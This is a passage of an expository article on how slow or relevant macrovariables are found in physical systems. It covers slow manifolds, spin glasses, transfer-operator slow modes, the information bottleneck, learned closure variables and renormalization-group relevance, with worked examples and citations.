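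One can still start with the approximation p = −buv, r = 0 and add corrections in powers of ε. In the earlier worked example, the same method gives m = 1 + ε + 2ε² + 5ε³ + …, which converges to the exact answer if ε is less than 1/4. In Lorenz's model the coefficients grow roughly like factorials, so the series diverges however small ε is.

A divergent series can still be extremely accurate if one stops near its smallest term. Suppose the nth correction were n!εⁿ. For the atmosphere, Vanneste puts ε at about 0.1, so the corrections would shrink until about the tenth, which is roughly 0.0004, and then grow. For the oceans, ε is about 0.01, and the smallest correction would be about 10^-42. The actual sizes depend on the strength of the waves, but the remaining error is also exponentially small. This error corresponds to real gravity waves, which the slow motion keeps generating however carefully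 one chooses the starting state.

More realistic equations behave similarly. Temam and Wirosoetisno, in *Slow Manifolds and Invariant Sets of the Primitive Equations* (2011), credit Warn with the idea of a "fuzzy manifold", a thin layer in which gravity waves are very weak but not absent. They cite an exact solution, discovered in 2004, that generates gravity waves spontaneously and so effectively rules out a perfect slow manifold in general. They also show that, with viscosity and steady forcing, the atmosphere's state eventually enters an exponentially thin layer of this kind. Their proof assumes a then-unproved limit on how rough the flow can become.

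The layer doesn't always thicken gradually as ε grows. Bokhove and Shepherd (1996), in *On Hamiltonian balanced dynamics and the slowest invariant manifold*, found that the slowest invariant set in the frictionless five-equation model is a fractal, with gaps at every scale. The gaps take up almost no room when the coupling between the waves is weak, but the set shrinks as the coupling gets stronger. *The emergence of fast oscillations in a reduced primitive equation model* (2017) reports that, in one of Lorenz's earlier models, fast oscillations are absent over a range of ε and then appear abruptly at a critical value.

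Whether an exact slow manifold exists matters less for forecasting than it seems to. Roberts (2018) argues that, for any system of this type, there is another arbitrarily close to it that has a slow manifold, at least over a limited region. Since no weather model matches the atmosphere exactly, forecasters could never tell the two systems apart by measurement. Requiring variables to be perfectly autonomous would rule out the slow variables that make weather forecasting possible, even though the error from treating them as autonomous is much smaller than the measurement errors. The size of that error is a better guide, along with some warning of where it suddenly grows.

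### Glasses

All of these methods need a gap between the fast and slow time scales, and some materials don't have one. The best-studied example is the spin glass, a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others opposite ways. No arrangement satisfies every pair, so the material has a huge number of metastable states, which are arrangements separated by energy barriers. Shalizi and Moore report that a spin glass's response to an oscillating magnetic field varies with the field's frequency over sixteen orders of magnitude.

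This enormous range comes from a much smaller range of barrier heights. The typical time to cross a barrier of height E is

τ = τ₀ e^(E/kT)

where kT is the typical thermal energy and τ₀ is a microscopic time, here taken to be 10^-12 seconds. A barrier of 20 kT takes about half a millisecond to cross. At 40 kT it takes nearly three days, and at 60 kT more than three million years. A spread of only 37 kT is enough to cover sixteen orders of magnitude.

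In an experiment that lasts an hour, the material crosses the low barriers many times, so one can average over the states they separate. It almost never crosses the highest barriers, so one can treat them as impassable. Neither approximation works for barriers that take about an hour to cross. Running the experiment for a second or a day instead doesn't help, because other barriers take about that long to cross. In the Mori-Zwanzig formalism, the memory of a few bulk variables such as the magnetisation never becomes short compared with the experiment. A sample's response therefore depends on how long ago it was cooled, which physicists call ageing.

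Shalizi and Moore argue that spin glasses only appear to contradict their view that the right variables can remove memory. They propose tracking the probability that the material is in each metastable state it can reach. The current probabilities are enough to calculate future ones without any record of the sample's history. These variables are therefore autonomous in principle, but in standard models the number of metastable states grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so the list of probabilities for even a small sample is far too long to measure or store.

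## How are slow modes found from a system's dynamics or from data?

In the fast-slow equations of the last section, ε marks the fast variables. A film of clouds or a simulation of a protein has no such label, and its slowest quantity may be a complicated function of thousands of measured variables. Researchers usually find this quantity by studying how probability distributions over the microstates change with time.

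### The transfer operator

The transfer operator is the linear rule that carries a probability distribution over states forward by a fixed time τ, called the lag time. For a Markov process with a finite number of states, it is the table of transition probabilities. "Linear" means that an equal mixture of two starting distributions evolves into an equal mixture of the two results, even if individual states move chaotically.

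For example, suppose the starting value x of the doubling map has the sloping probability density 1 + a(x − ½). After one step the density is 1 + (a/2)(x − ½), so the slope has halved. Each step doubles the distance between neighbouring states but makes the distribution smoother.

A pattern that the operator only multiplies by a number is an eigenfunction, and the number is its eigenvalue, Λ. The slope above has Λ = ½. Klus, Nüske and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation*, also describe a twin operator, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, which acts on functions of the state instead of on distributions. It replaces a function with its expected value a time τ later, so its eigenfunctions φ satisfy

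E[φ(X₍t+τ₎) | X₍t₎ = x] = Λ φ(x)

Each φ is therefore a macrovariable whose expected future depends only on its own present value. A constant function always qualifies, with Λ = 1. For the other eigenfunctions, the expected value shrinks by a factor of |Λ| in each lag time and falls to about 37% of its starting size in the decay time

t = −τ / ln|Λ|

A slow mode has |Λ| close to 1. The slope in the doubling map, by contrast, has a decay time of only 1.4 steps. If Λ is complex, the mode oscillates as it decays. Klus and colleagues note that this can't happen in a reversible system, one whose equilibrium behaviour looks the same when run backwards, because its eigenvalues are all real.

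### A chain with two wells

Consider a particle that hops between four states in a row. These are its chances of going from one state to another in a single step:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 form one well, and states 3 and 4 form another. The particle moves around easily within a well but rarely crosses to the other. The chain is its own mirror image, so each eigenfunction must have the form (a, b, b, a) or (a, b, −b, −a). Trying each form leaves a pair of equations for a and b, with these solutions:

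| Eigenvalue Λ | Decay time in steps | Values on states 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never decays | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.990 | 101 | 1, 0.975, −0.975, −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 0.190 | 0.60 | 0.975, −1, 1, −0.975 |

The slow mode is positive in the left well and negative in the right one, so its sign identifies the well the particle is in. Its size hardly varies within a well. The two fast modes contain almost all the information about the particle's position within its well, and they decay away after a few steps.

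Each well is a metastable state because the particle moves around inside it quickly but takes a long time to leave. A system with m metastable states generally has m eigenvalues close to 1, including the one that equals exactly 1.

The well label is one bit, and it is soon as useful for forecasting as the exact state. If all four states are equally likely to begin with, the exact state has 0.992 bits of mutual information with the state one step later, and the label has 0.960. Ten steps ahead, both figures are 0.726. The label also comes close to following a rule of its own. Treating it as a Markov process that switches with probability 0.005 per step gives a decay time of 99.5 steps, when the true figure is 100.8. The small error arises because the particle can cross only from states 2 and 3. (Exact agreement requires a property called lumpability, which comes later.)

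### From slow modes to coarse grains

In larger systems the wells aren't visible in advance. Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, use the slow modes to find them. They argue that if a system can get from one microstate to another quickly, the slow modes must have similar values at both. They therefore define a distance between microstates x and y:

d²(x, y) = Σ (φₖ(x) − φₖ(y))² / (1 − |Λₖ|ᵗ)

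The sum runs over all modes except the constant one, and t is the time scale of observation in steps. The denominator is small for a slow mode, so a difference in that mode adds a lot to the sum. A clustering program then groups nearby microstates into cells, or "grains".

In the four-state chain with t = 1, d² is 10 between states 1 and 2 and 400 between states 2 and 3, so the wells stand out. With t = 1,000, both values are 8. An observer who looks only once every thousand steps has no reason to group the states into these wells, because the well the particle was in at one look doesn't affect where it is at the next.

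One of Schulman and Gaveau's tests uses a ring of ten spins, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to align. At a low temperature, the slowest mode lasts about 77,000 steps and the next about 250. The slowest mode closely follows the magnetisation, the number of up spins minus the number of down spins. If two magnetisations differ by four or more, the ranges of slow-mode values for their states don't overlap. Schulman and Gaveau also ran the clustering program on a model of this kind. It sorted the states into grains, with nearly equal magnetisation within each grain, although the distance formula doesn't use magnetisation.

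The method doesn't always find the variable a physicist would choose. For particles diffusing independently around a ring, using a related distance between microstates did not recover the density. The calculation treated the particles as distinguishable, so swapping two that were far apart gave a microstate far from the original, even though the density was unchanged.

Schulman and Gaveau call their criteria objective but admit that they don't lead to a unique answer. Several distance formulas are reasonable, and both the grains and the entropy calculated from them depend on the time scale of observation. A fluctuation that one observer treats as random may look predictable to someone observing on a shorter time scale. The scheme also fails if no group of eigenvalues lies close to 1.

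### The information bottleneck

People usually want slow variables because they help with prediction. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, ask for predictive variables directly and prove that, under strong compression, the answer is the slowest mode. They use the information bottleneck, a general method of compression that keeps only what is informative about some chosen target. Here the target is the future microstate, and the best macrovariable Z is the one that minimises

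I(Z₍t₎; X₍t₎) − β I(Z₍t₎; X₍t+τ₎)

The first term is the number of bits Z keeps about the present microstate, and the second contains the number of bits Z provides about the future one. The number β is the most bits we are willing to store for each bit about the future. Z can be partly random here, so we replace the fixed rule f with a probability p(z|x) of assigning the value z to the microstate x.

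Z can't reveal more about the future than it keeps about the present. If β is 1 or less, it is therefore best to keep nothing. As β rises, it eventually reaches a threshold where keeping something is worthwhile. Schmitt and colleagues prove that just above this threshold the best rule is approximately

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(β Λ₁ φ₁(x) f₁(z))

where φ₁ is the slowest eigenfunction and f₁(z) describes how strongly each value of z is tied to it. All the other details of x drop out. The proof has three main steps:

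1. The known formula for the best rule contains the probability of each future microstate given the present one. They rewrite this probability as a sum over the modes of the transfer operator, each weighted by its eigenvalue.
2. They start from the rule that ignores x and work out how the objective changes when Z begins to depend slightly on mode n.
3. At equilibrium, the change is proportional to Λₙ²(1 − βΛₙ²). It becomes negative, which is an improvement, once β exceeds 1/Λₙ². The slowest mode has the largest eigenvalue, so it crosses its threshold before the others.

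A small amount of information about mode n provides Λₙ² times as much information about the future. In the four-state chain, the threshold is 1.02 for the slow mode and about 25 and 28 for the fast modes. For forecasts ten steps ahead, the slow mode's threshold rises only to 1.22, while the lower of the two fast-mode thresholds rises to about 10^14.

The theorem assumes that the full dynamics are Markov, that the system is in a statistical steady state, and that a discrete set of modes describes the dynamics well. The last assumption usually holds if there is a little noise, but it can fail for purely deterministic motion. Away from equilibrium, as in a continually stirred fluid, some of the second-slowest mode mixes into the result, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the forecast time increases.

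The ranking also depends on return per bit, not total information. Suppose a system has two independent switches. One is on half the time and has a decay time of 100 steps. The other is on one thousandth of the time and has a decay time of 1,000 steps. Strong compression selects the second switch, although its state carries only 0.011 bits, compared with a full bit for the first. With room to store exactly one bit, the first switch is the better choice.

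Schmitt and colleagues also study this milder kind of compression, which limits only the number of values Z can take. Their example is a particle in a landscape with two large wells, each divided into two smaller ones. With weak noise, Z's information about the future rises to about two bits when Z has four values, one for each small well, and then levels off. With strong noise, the particle hops freely between neighbouring small wells, so two values capture nearly all of the information. The right level of detail therefore depends on the noise as well as the landscape.

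The resulting variables usually have some memory, even if the microstate has none. When Z records only which of two wells a particle is in, a recent crossing suggests that the particle is still near the boundary and may soon go back. Going from two cells to four increased this memory, because the particle was then near a boundary more often, but with many more cells the memory faded.

### Estimating the modes from data

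For most real systems, nobody can write down the transfer operator, so the standard methods estimate it from pairs of measurements taken a time τ apart. Researchers in different fields developed these methods separately, but Klus and colleagues show that they are closely related.

- Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA), which is common in molecular simulation, looks for the weighted sum of the measured quantities that is most strongly correlated with its own value a time τ later.
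- Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), from fluid dynamics, finds the matrix that best turns each snapshot into the next one, and then calculates the matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
- Extended versions of both apply the same idea to a list of nonlinear functions of the measurements, such as powers and products.

Klus and colleagues describe the best choice of functions for the extended methods as an open problem. If the list can't represent the true eigenfunctions, the answer is inaccurate, but a list that is too long may fit the noise. Neural methods such as VAMPnets have a network learn the functions instead.

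All of these methods need a record long enough to contain the slow events. The four-state chain crosses between wells once every 200 steps on average. A record of 1,000 steps would contain about five crossings, so the estimated crossing rate could easily be off by 40% or more. A record of 50 steps would have a 78% chance of containing no crossings, in which case no method could find the other well.

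### Chaos, clouds and bacteria

Schmitt and colleagues also trained neural networks on an approximate version of the bottleneck objective. They tested their approach on simulations with known answers and on films, for which the answer is often unknown.

One of the chaotic simulations was the Lorenz system, with only one of its three variables visible. That variable isn't Markov by itself. Adding earlier readings increased the information about the future until there were five or six, and further readings didn't help. This agrees with Takens's theorem, which implies that seven readings are enough here.

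Another simulation shows that the number of variables needed depends on their purpose. A driven wave settled into a motion with two independent frequencies, which traces out the surface of a doughnut in state space. Two learned variables contained essentially all the information about the future, but they jumped suddenly because the doughnut's surface can't be flattened without cutting it. With four variables, a program that searches for simple equations found the correct linear ones.

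They then studied the swirls that form behind an obstacle in a steady flow. In a simulation with around 100,000 pixels, the learned variables matched the slow modes found by dynamic mode decomposition. The network also found a similar pattern in a laboratory film and in a satellite film of clouds near Guadalupe Island. The satellite result is weaker evidence because the film has only 62 frames and covers less than one full oscillation, which is too short to test whether the variables would predict the next one. Its main support is that the network's pattern has the symmetry expected from the simulation.

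The bacteria were a better test, because the researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They received films, at one image an hour, of ten cyanobacteria colonies whose cells glowed according to the state of their daily clocks. One image doesn't show whether the glow is rising or falling, so the network received two images taken three hours apart and had to keep what they revealed about the colony eight hours later. Two variables were enough, and together they moved in a circle. The circle was large for some colonies and small for others, and in the colonies with large circles the cells kept time with each other. The researchers learned only afterwards that the colonies had received different concentrations of a chemical that affects the clock proteins, and these concentrations matched the two groups.

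They compared their network with TICA-related methods, DMD and several other neural networks on the same films, and judged by eye that its variables were the smoothest and easiest to interpret. The comparison used only one small dataset. They still recommend trying linear methods first on a new system, because those are faster and simpler.

### Learned closure variables

Like Acharya, several projects in 2026 add variables to the ones people care about until the current values of the whole set are enough to predict how it changes. They train neural networks to find these extra variables, known as closure variables, instead of using delayed measurements.

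*Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the behaviour of large systems from simulations of small patches. One test used the Ising model, a square grid of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. The researchers chose two macrovariables, the magnetisation and the fraction of neighbouring pairs whose spins point in opposite directions, and a neural network added two more. If every spin instead interacted equally with every other, the magnetisation would be the only macrovariable needed.

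Chen and colleagues simulated patches of 16 × 16 spins and used the learned model to predict larger grids near the critical temperature, where the spins start to order. In the model, the magnetisation changed with grid size with an exponent of 0.129, compared with the exact theoretical value of 0.125. The exponent for the magnetisation's sensitivity to a magnetic field was 1.67, compared with 1.75 in theory. They also modelled an alloy of niobium, molybdenum and tantalum with up to 524,288 atoms. Six measures of which elements sit next to each other were enough for the alloy, without any closure variables. They acknowledge that learned closure variables can be redundant or have no clear physical meaning.

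A common way to train such networks is to require that the microstate can be reconstructed from the macrovariables. This is awkward for a gas or a liquid, because identical particles can be listed in any order. In *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics*, Han, Chen and Li (2026) have the network reconstruct a smoothed map of the particles' positions instead. For 300 interacting particles, it predicted the average interaction energy with a mean error of about 0.005%, and it did equally well with 400 particles. The error rose to 0.04% when the particles started in a different kind of pattern.

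The method did worse on videos of a polymer, a long chain molecule, stretching in a flow. It predicted the length well for molecules that stretched quickly or at medium speed, but it predicted that the slow ones would stretch faster than they did. The researchers suggest that the slow and fast molecules looked too similar at the start. They also warn that any such method will struggle when small microscopic differences have large macroscopic effects.

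Han, Zhao and Li (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier project, attribute much of the problem to reconstruction itself. In *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics Without Reconstructing Microscopic States*, they point out that a network with limited capacity will store whatever varies most, even if it is irrelevant to the quantity of interest. But simply dropping the reconstruction requirement lets the network reduce the error in predicting its internal variables without improving its forecasts. This is a subtler version of the problem with a constant, which is perfectly predictable but useless. Suppose the network divides all its internal variables by 100, then multiplies by 100 to read out the answer. The squared error in predicting the internal variables falls by a factor of 10,000, but the forecasts are exactly as wrong as before.

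They solve this by alternating between two stages of training. One stage adjusts the variables while the law of motion and the targets it has to predict are held fixed, and the other adjusts the law while the variables are held fixed. They compared this method with six others, including one based on VAMPnets. The table gives each error as a multiple of the standard deviation of the quantity being predicted.

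| System | Quantities predicted | New method | Best rival | VAMPnets method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic on a grid of 10,000 sites | Fractions susceptible, infected and recovered | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Two kinds of particle mixing | Size and number of clusters | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Polymer images of 50,000 pixels | Length | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the first two tests, the new method's lead over the best rival is about as large as the variation between its training runs, and there were only three runs. The polymer result is much clearer. Only the new method captured the delayed stretching of the slow molecules, so the images must have contained enough information to tell these molecules from the others. All the methods used the same type of network to read the images, which suggests that the training objective made the difference.

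VAMPnets looks for slow modes without using information about which quantities matter, and a separate step then estimates those quantities from the modes. Its errors were larger than the new method's, which suggests that the slowest modes can miss information needed for a particular forecast. But VAMPnets was also limited to linear, deterministic dynamics, while the new method could learn nonlinear, stochastic dynamics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of variables.

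## What does renormalization count as relevant?

The last two sections mostly ranked variables by how slowly they change. The renormalization group ranks the ingredients of a model by how much they matter at large distances. Leo Kadanoff, Kenneth Wilson and other physicists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to explain phase transitions, such as the one at which heated iron loses its magnetism. It turns a model of small parts into a model of larger ones:

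1. Group neighbouring parts, and replace each group with a single new part.
2. Rewrite the model for the new parts, by finding the interaction strengths, or couplings, that give them the right probabilities.
3. Rescale all lengths, so that the new parts are as far apart as the old ones were.
4. Repeat.

The renormalization group isn't a group in the mathematical sense. The Oxford lecture notes *An overview of the renormalization "group"* point out that every operation in a group must have an inverse, and a step that discards detail has none.

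### One step on a chain of spins

A chain of Ising spins can be solved exactly. Each spin S is +1 or −1, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ SᵢSᵢ₊₁). The coupling K measures how strongly neighbouring spins tend to align, and heating the chain lowers K.

Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, remove every second spin by adding up the probabilities for both of its values. For a spin between S₁ and S₃, the sum is

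e^(K(S₁ + S₃)) + e^(−K(S₁ + S₃))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if S₁ and S₃ agree and 2 if they disagree. The two remaining spins therefore behave as if they were directly coupled, with a new strength K′ that satisfies e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. An equivalent form is

tanh K′ = tanh² K

This is because tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins, and the correlation between spins two places apart is its square. If K starts at 1, it falls to about 0.66 after one step, then to 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The chain looks increasingly hot at larger scales, until its spins seem independent.

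A fixed point is a model that a renormalization step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at K = ∞, where the temperature is zero and all the spins agree. Even a chain that starts very close to the second moves away from it. At K = 5, only about one neighbouring pair in 22,000 disagrees, but each step at first nearly doubles that fraction, and after 14 steps it is 39%. Distant spins are therefore nearly independent at any temperature above zero, so the chain has no phase transition there.

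Singh and Singh also consider a chain whose couplings alternate between K₁ and K₂. Removing every second spin leaves a uniform chain, with tanh K′ = tanh K₁ tanh K₂. For example, a chain with alternating couplings of 2 and 0.5 reduces to the same chain as one with a uniform coupling of about 0.81, so no measurement of the remaining spins could show that the original couplings alternated.

### Relevant, irrelevant and marginal perturbations

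Near a fixed point, one can usually split a small change to the model into separate perturbations, each of which grows or shrinks by a constant factor at every step:

u′ = b^y u

Here u is the size of the perturbation, b is the factor by which the step coarsens the length scale, and y is a number that depends on the perturbation.

- A relevant perturbation has y > 0 and grows.
- An irrelevant perturbation has y < 0 and shrinks.
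- A marginal perturbation has y = 0, so to a first approximation it stays the same.

Near zero temperature, the fraction of disagreeing neighbours in the chain doubles when b = 2, so it is a relevant perturbation with y = 1.

A square grid of spins has a phase transition. Below a critical temperature, most spins point the same way, and above it they have no overall direction. At the critical temperature, the grid contains patches of aligned spins of every size, so a coarser picture of it looks statistically the same as a detailed one. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) lists two relevant parameters here, the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature. The table shows how much each one grows when the resolution is repeatedly halved, with two other cases for comparison.

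| Perturbation | y | One halving | Five halvings | Ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 15/8 | × 3.7 | × 660 | × 440,000 |
| Temperature | 1 | × 2 | × 32 | × 1,024 |
| Any marginal perturbation | 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| An irrelevant perturbation with y = −2 | −2 | × 0.25 | × 0.001 | × 0.000001 |

If the temperature is 0.1% away from the critical value, the difference is hard to notice in a small region. After ten halvings of the grid's resolution, the difference has grown to the equivalent of about 100%, and the grid no longer looks critical.

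Real magnets differ in their lattices and in the details of their forces, but near the critical point most of these differences are irrelevant perturbations. Their effects shrink at larger length scales, which explains why very different materials follow the same large-scale laws. Physicists call this universality, and it extends to fluids near the critical point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, with density corresponding to magnetisation.

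Relevance also singles out macrovariables. In the formula for the energy, the magnetic field multiplies the magnetisation. Changing the temperature changes the weight on the number of agreeing neighbours. The two relevant perturbations therefore correspond to two macrovariables, magnetisation and energy. Physicists call such quantities operators, and call an operator relevant if its perturbation is relevant.

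Large-scale behaviour is very sensitive to relevant perturbations, so "relevant" doesn't mean stable, nor does it mean important to people. The behaviour is robust only in that it is insensitive to all other perturbations.

### Choosing how to group the spins

Removing spins is messier on the grid than on the chain, because each spin has four neighbours and removing it couples all four to each other. The new model therefore contains kinds of interaction that the old one didn't, and further steps add more. Physicists have to approximate, and the results depend on the approximation they choose. In lecture notes from MIT, a crude grouping rule gives y ≈ 1.37 for the magnetic field, while the exact value is 1.875. A more elaborate version gives 1.053 for the temperature, close to the exact value of 1, but the notes describe this agreement as probably accidental.

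Instead of calculating the new couplings by hand, one can also simulate the original model, group the simulated spins, and estimate which couplings would produce the grouped data, as *Learning of Statistical Field Theories* (2025) describes. But for some models and grouping rules, no well-behaved set of couplings exists. Mathematicians are still working on this problem, for example in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (2026).

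Even simple systems allow more than one renormalization rule. Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, constructed a continuous range of exact renormalization groups for one-dimensional Ising systems.

### Which parameters can one measure from a distance?

An irrelevant perturbation should be hard to detect in coarse data. Machta, Chachra and colleagues tested this idea in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of different observations respond to a small change in a parameter. If the Fisher information halves, measuring the parameter equally well takes twice as much data.

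Their first model has particles on a line, all starting at the same site. At each time step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites in either direction. The model's seven parameters are the probabilities of these moves, and each equals 1/7. After one step, one can read each parameter directly from the number of particles at the corresponding site, so all seven are equally easy to measure.

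After many steps, the parameters are no longer equally easy to measure. The table shows how the Fisher information about the most measurable combinations of parameters changes with the time t before the observation.

| What the combination controls | Fisher information grows as | Effect of waiting 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Creation or loss of particles | t^1.5 | × 1,000 |
| Average drift | t^0.5 | × 10 |
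| Diffusion constant (how fast the particles spread) | t^−0.5 | × 0.1 |
| Skew (lopsidedness) of the distribution | t^−1.5 | × 0.001 |

The remaining combinations fade even faster, so the shape of individual hops soon makes no visible difference. This is why the diffusion equation, which needs at most the first three quantities, works for so many substances. Machta and colleagues note that someone watching particles diffuse in water could not work out the bond angle of a water molecule, and wouldn't need it to predict the diffusion.

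Drift is relevant because it accumulates faster than random spreading. Suppose a particle drifts 0.01 sites per step and its random motion is typically one site per step. After 100 steps, it has drifted one site, compared with a random spread of ten. After a million steps, it has drifted 10,000 sites, compared with a spread of 1,000.

Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, analyse a different measurement, in which an observer records one particle's path but keeps only every nth position. Information about drift doesn't change, because the best estimate uses only the two ends of the path. Information about the diffusion constant, a marginal parameter, falls by a factor of n because fewer data points remain. Information about the skew falls by a factor of n².

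In their second test, Machta and colleagues used a 64 × 64 Ising grid at its critical point. Its 13 parameters were a magnetic field and various couplings between nearby spins. The researchers repeatedly discarded half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern and calculated how much the remaining spins revealed about the original parameters. The information hardly fell for two combinations of parameters, the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature, which are the two relevant perturbations. For the other combinations, the theory predicts that the information changes by a factor of b^(2y−2) per step, with b = √2 here, and the simulation agreed. If y = −1, for example, three quarters of the information disappears at each step. Half is lost with the discarded spins, and half of the rest is lost because the perturbation has less effect on the remaining spins.

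Models in many other fields have a similar hierarchy. Researchers call a model "sloppy" if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. Machta and colleagues give examples from cell biology, radioactive decay and neural networks. In such models the Fisher information can differ between combinations by a factor of 10^10 or more, so measuring the least important combination can take at least that many times as much data as measuring the most important one.

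This hierarchy depends on what people measure. Machta and colleagues point out that it need not appear in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. The hopping model also has no hierarchy if people measure it after a single step.

### Information about distant regions

The studies of Fisher information start with a model and ask which parameters matter. To find macrovariables directly from data, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, propose choosing the ones that carry the most information about distant parts of the system. Their method divides the system into a small block, a buffer zone around it, and the environment beyond the buffer. It then looks for the function Z of the block that maximises

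I(Z; environment)

while limiting how many values Z can take. The buffer excludes correlations that extend only a short distance. Without it, Z could score well by describing details at the block's edge that affect only its immediate neighbours.

Their neural network gave equal weight to each spin in a block of four Ising spins, so Z recorded which way most of them pointed. Kadanoff had proposed the same kind of grouping in 1966. They applied the learned rule repeatedly and located the critical temperature to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent that describes how the size of the correlated patches grows near that temperature, and got 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

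A second test was harder because the right variables don't resemble the microscopic parts. Dimers are like dominoes that cover a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one of them. A single dimer carries little information about distant regions, but the covering constraint makes certain averages of the dimers, counted with alternating signs, behave like an electric field whose lines can't end. The network found these fields though it was given no information about them.

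The researchers also added pairs of spins that tended to match each other but had no connection to anything else. The network ignored these pairs despite their conspicuous pattern. A standard network trained to reproduce the data found different variables, another example of the problem with reconstruction described in the last section.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep this information. In *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) prove that if Z keeps all the information the block contains about its environment, the new model's interactions have no longer range than the old model's. Z usually has too few possible values to keep it all. Even then, they found that in the Ising chain the unwanted interactions weaken as a rule keeps more information.

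According to *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026), a step that loses none of this information is statistically reversible. A local operation can restore details with the right probabilities, but not the original details.

### The link to relevant operators

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, prove that the most informative variable and the most relevant operator coincide under strong compression. The theorem has the same form as the one about slow modes and the information bottleneck, with distance in place of time. If v is the arrangement of spins in the block, the best rule for assigning it a value z is

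p(z|v) ∝ p(z) exp(β ε² r(v) r̄(z))

Here r(v) measures the most relevant operator in the block, and r̄(z) is its average over the blocks that receive the value z. The number β has the same role as before, and the factor ε shrinks exponentially as the buffer gets thicker. No other details of the block enter the expression.

The most relevant operator's correlations fade most slowly with distance. At the critical point of a two-dimensional system, the correlation between an operator's values at two points a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ), where Δ, the scaling dimension, is 2 − y. For the Ising grid, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy. At ten times the distance, the magnetisation's correlation is still 56% of what it was, but the energy's is only 1%. Almost all the information a block gives about the system beyond a thick buffer therefore concerns the magnetisation.

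The proof assumes short-range interactions and a buffer much thicker than the system is wide. Gordon and colleagues found that the formula closely matched numerical solutions for a cylinder of Ising spins only three sites around.

In *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021), Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues developed a faster algorithm and applied it to dimers that prefer to lie side by side. At low temperatures, the dimers settle into one of four striped patterns, and the algorithm's variables recorded which one. At high temperatures, the variables were the electric fields instead. So the variables with the most long-range information can change with temperature, even when the microscopic parts and their interactions stay the same. The researchers also measured the scaling dimension of one learned variable as 1.00037, close to the theoretical value of exactly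 1.

Several other criteria lead to the same result. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) minimises the information that the discarded variables share with each other, and reports that this is equivalent to maximising the information that the kept variables share with their surroundings.

### Where relevance stops being a guide

Renormalization works best when a system looks similar at different scales. Strandkvist, Chvykov and Tikhonov (2020), in *Beyond RG*, point out that many systems, particularly in biology, lack this similarity. For example, a cell biologist may care about the total amount of a protein but not the amount of each variant, and that total isn't a large-scale version of anything. The paper proposes a more general method that gradually blurs the predictions someone doesn't care about and tracks which parameters become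 impossible to measure. Someone must first decide what to predict, and in ordinary renormalization that decision is to study large distances.

The information-based methods have similar limits. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), which considers using renormalization to understand neural networks, describes Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems. Gökmen and colleagues also used their algorithm to find the phase transition in a non-equilibrium model of particles that clump together and break apart, but they acknowledge that no theory yet explains why it should work there.

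Some irrelevant perturbations still matter at large scales, and physicists call them dangerously irrelevant. For example, in an Ising magnet with more than four dimensions, the term that limits the magnetisation's size is irrelevant at the critical point. Without it, though, the standard theory would predict an infinite magnetisation just below the critical temperature.

Relevance also describes changes to a model, such as a higher temperature, and not changes to one system's microstate, such as a flipped spin. The Ising model doesn't even include time. It gives the probability of each arrangement of spins, but no rule for getting from one arrangement to the next. Consider two such rules:

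- Individual spins flip at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. The total magnetisation then rises and falls.
- Neighbouring spins swap places. The total magnetisation then never changes, and magnetisation can only move from place to place.

With suitable probabilities, both rules produce the same equilibrium statistics at a given magnetisation, so we cannot infer from the equilibrium model which rule applies. Yet magnetisation is conserved under only one of them. Physicists can extend renormalization to motion, as the hopping model shows, but they have to specify the rule of motion first. Even then, knowing that magnetisation and energy are the relevant variables doesn't guarantee that their current values are enough to predict their future values. Chen and colleagues' network, for example, added two more variables to essentially the same pair.

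## When does a coarse description follow rules of its own?

In the two-well chain described earlier, the label for which well the particle is in followed a simple rule of its own only approximately. Lumpability is the test for an exact rule, and it requires that the states within each cell not differ in any way that affects which cell comes next. This condition doesn't involve slowness or large distances.

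### Merging two states out of three

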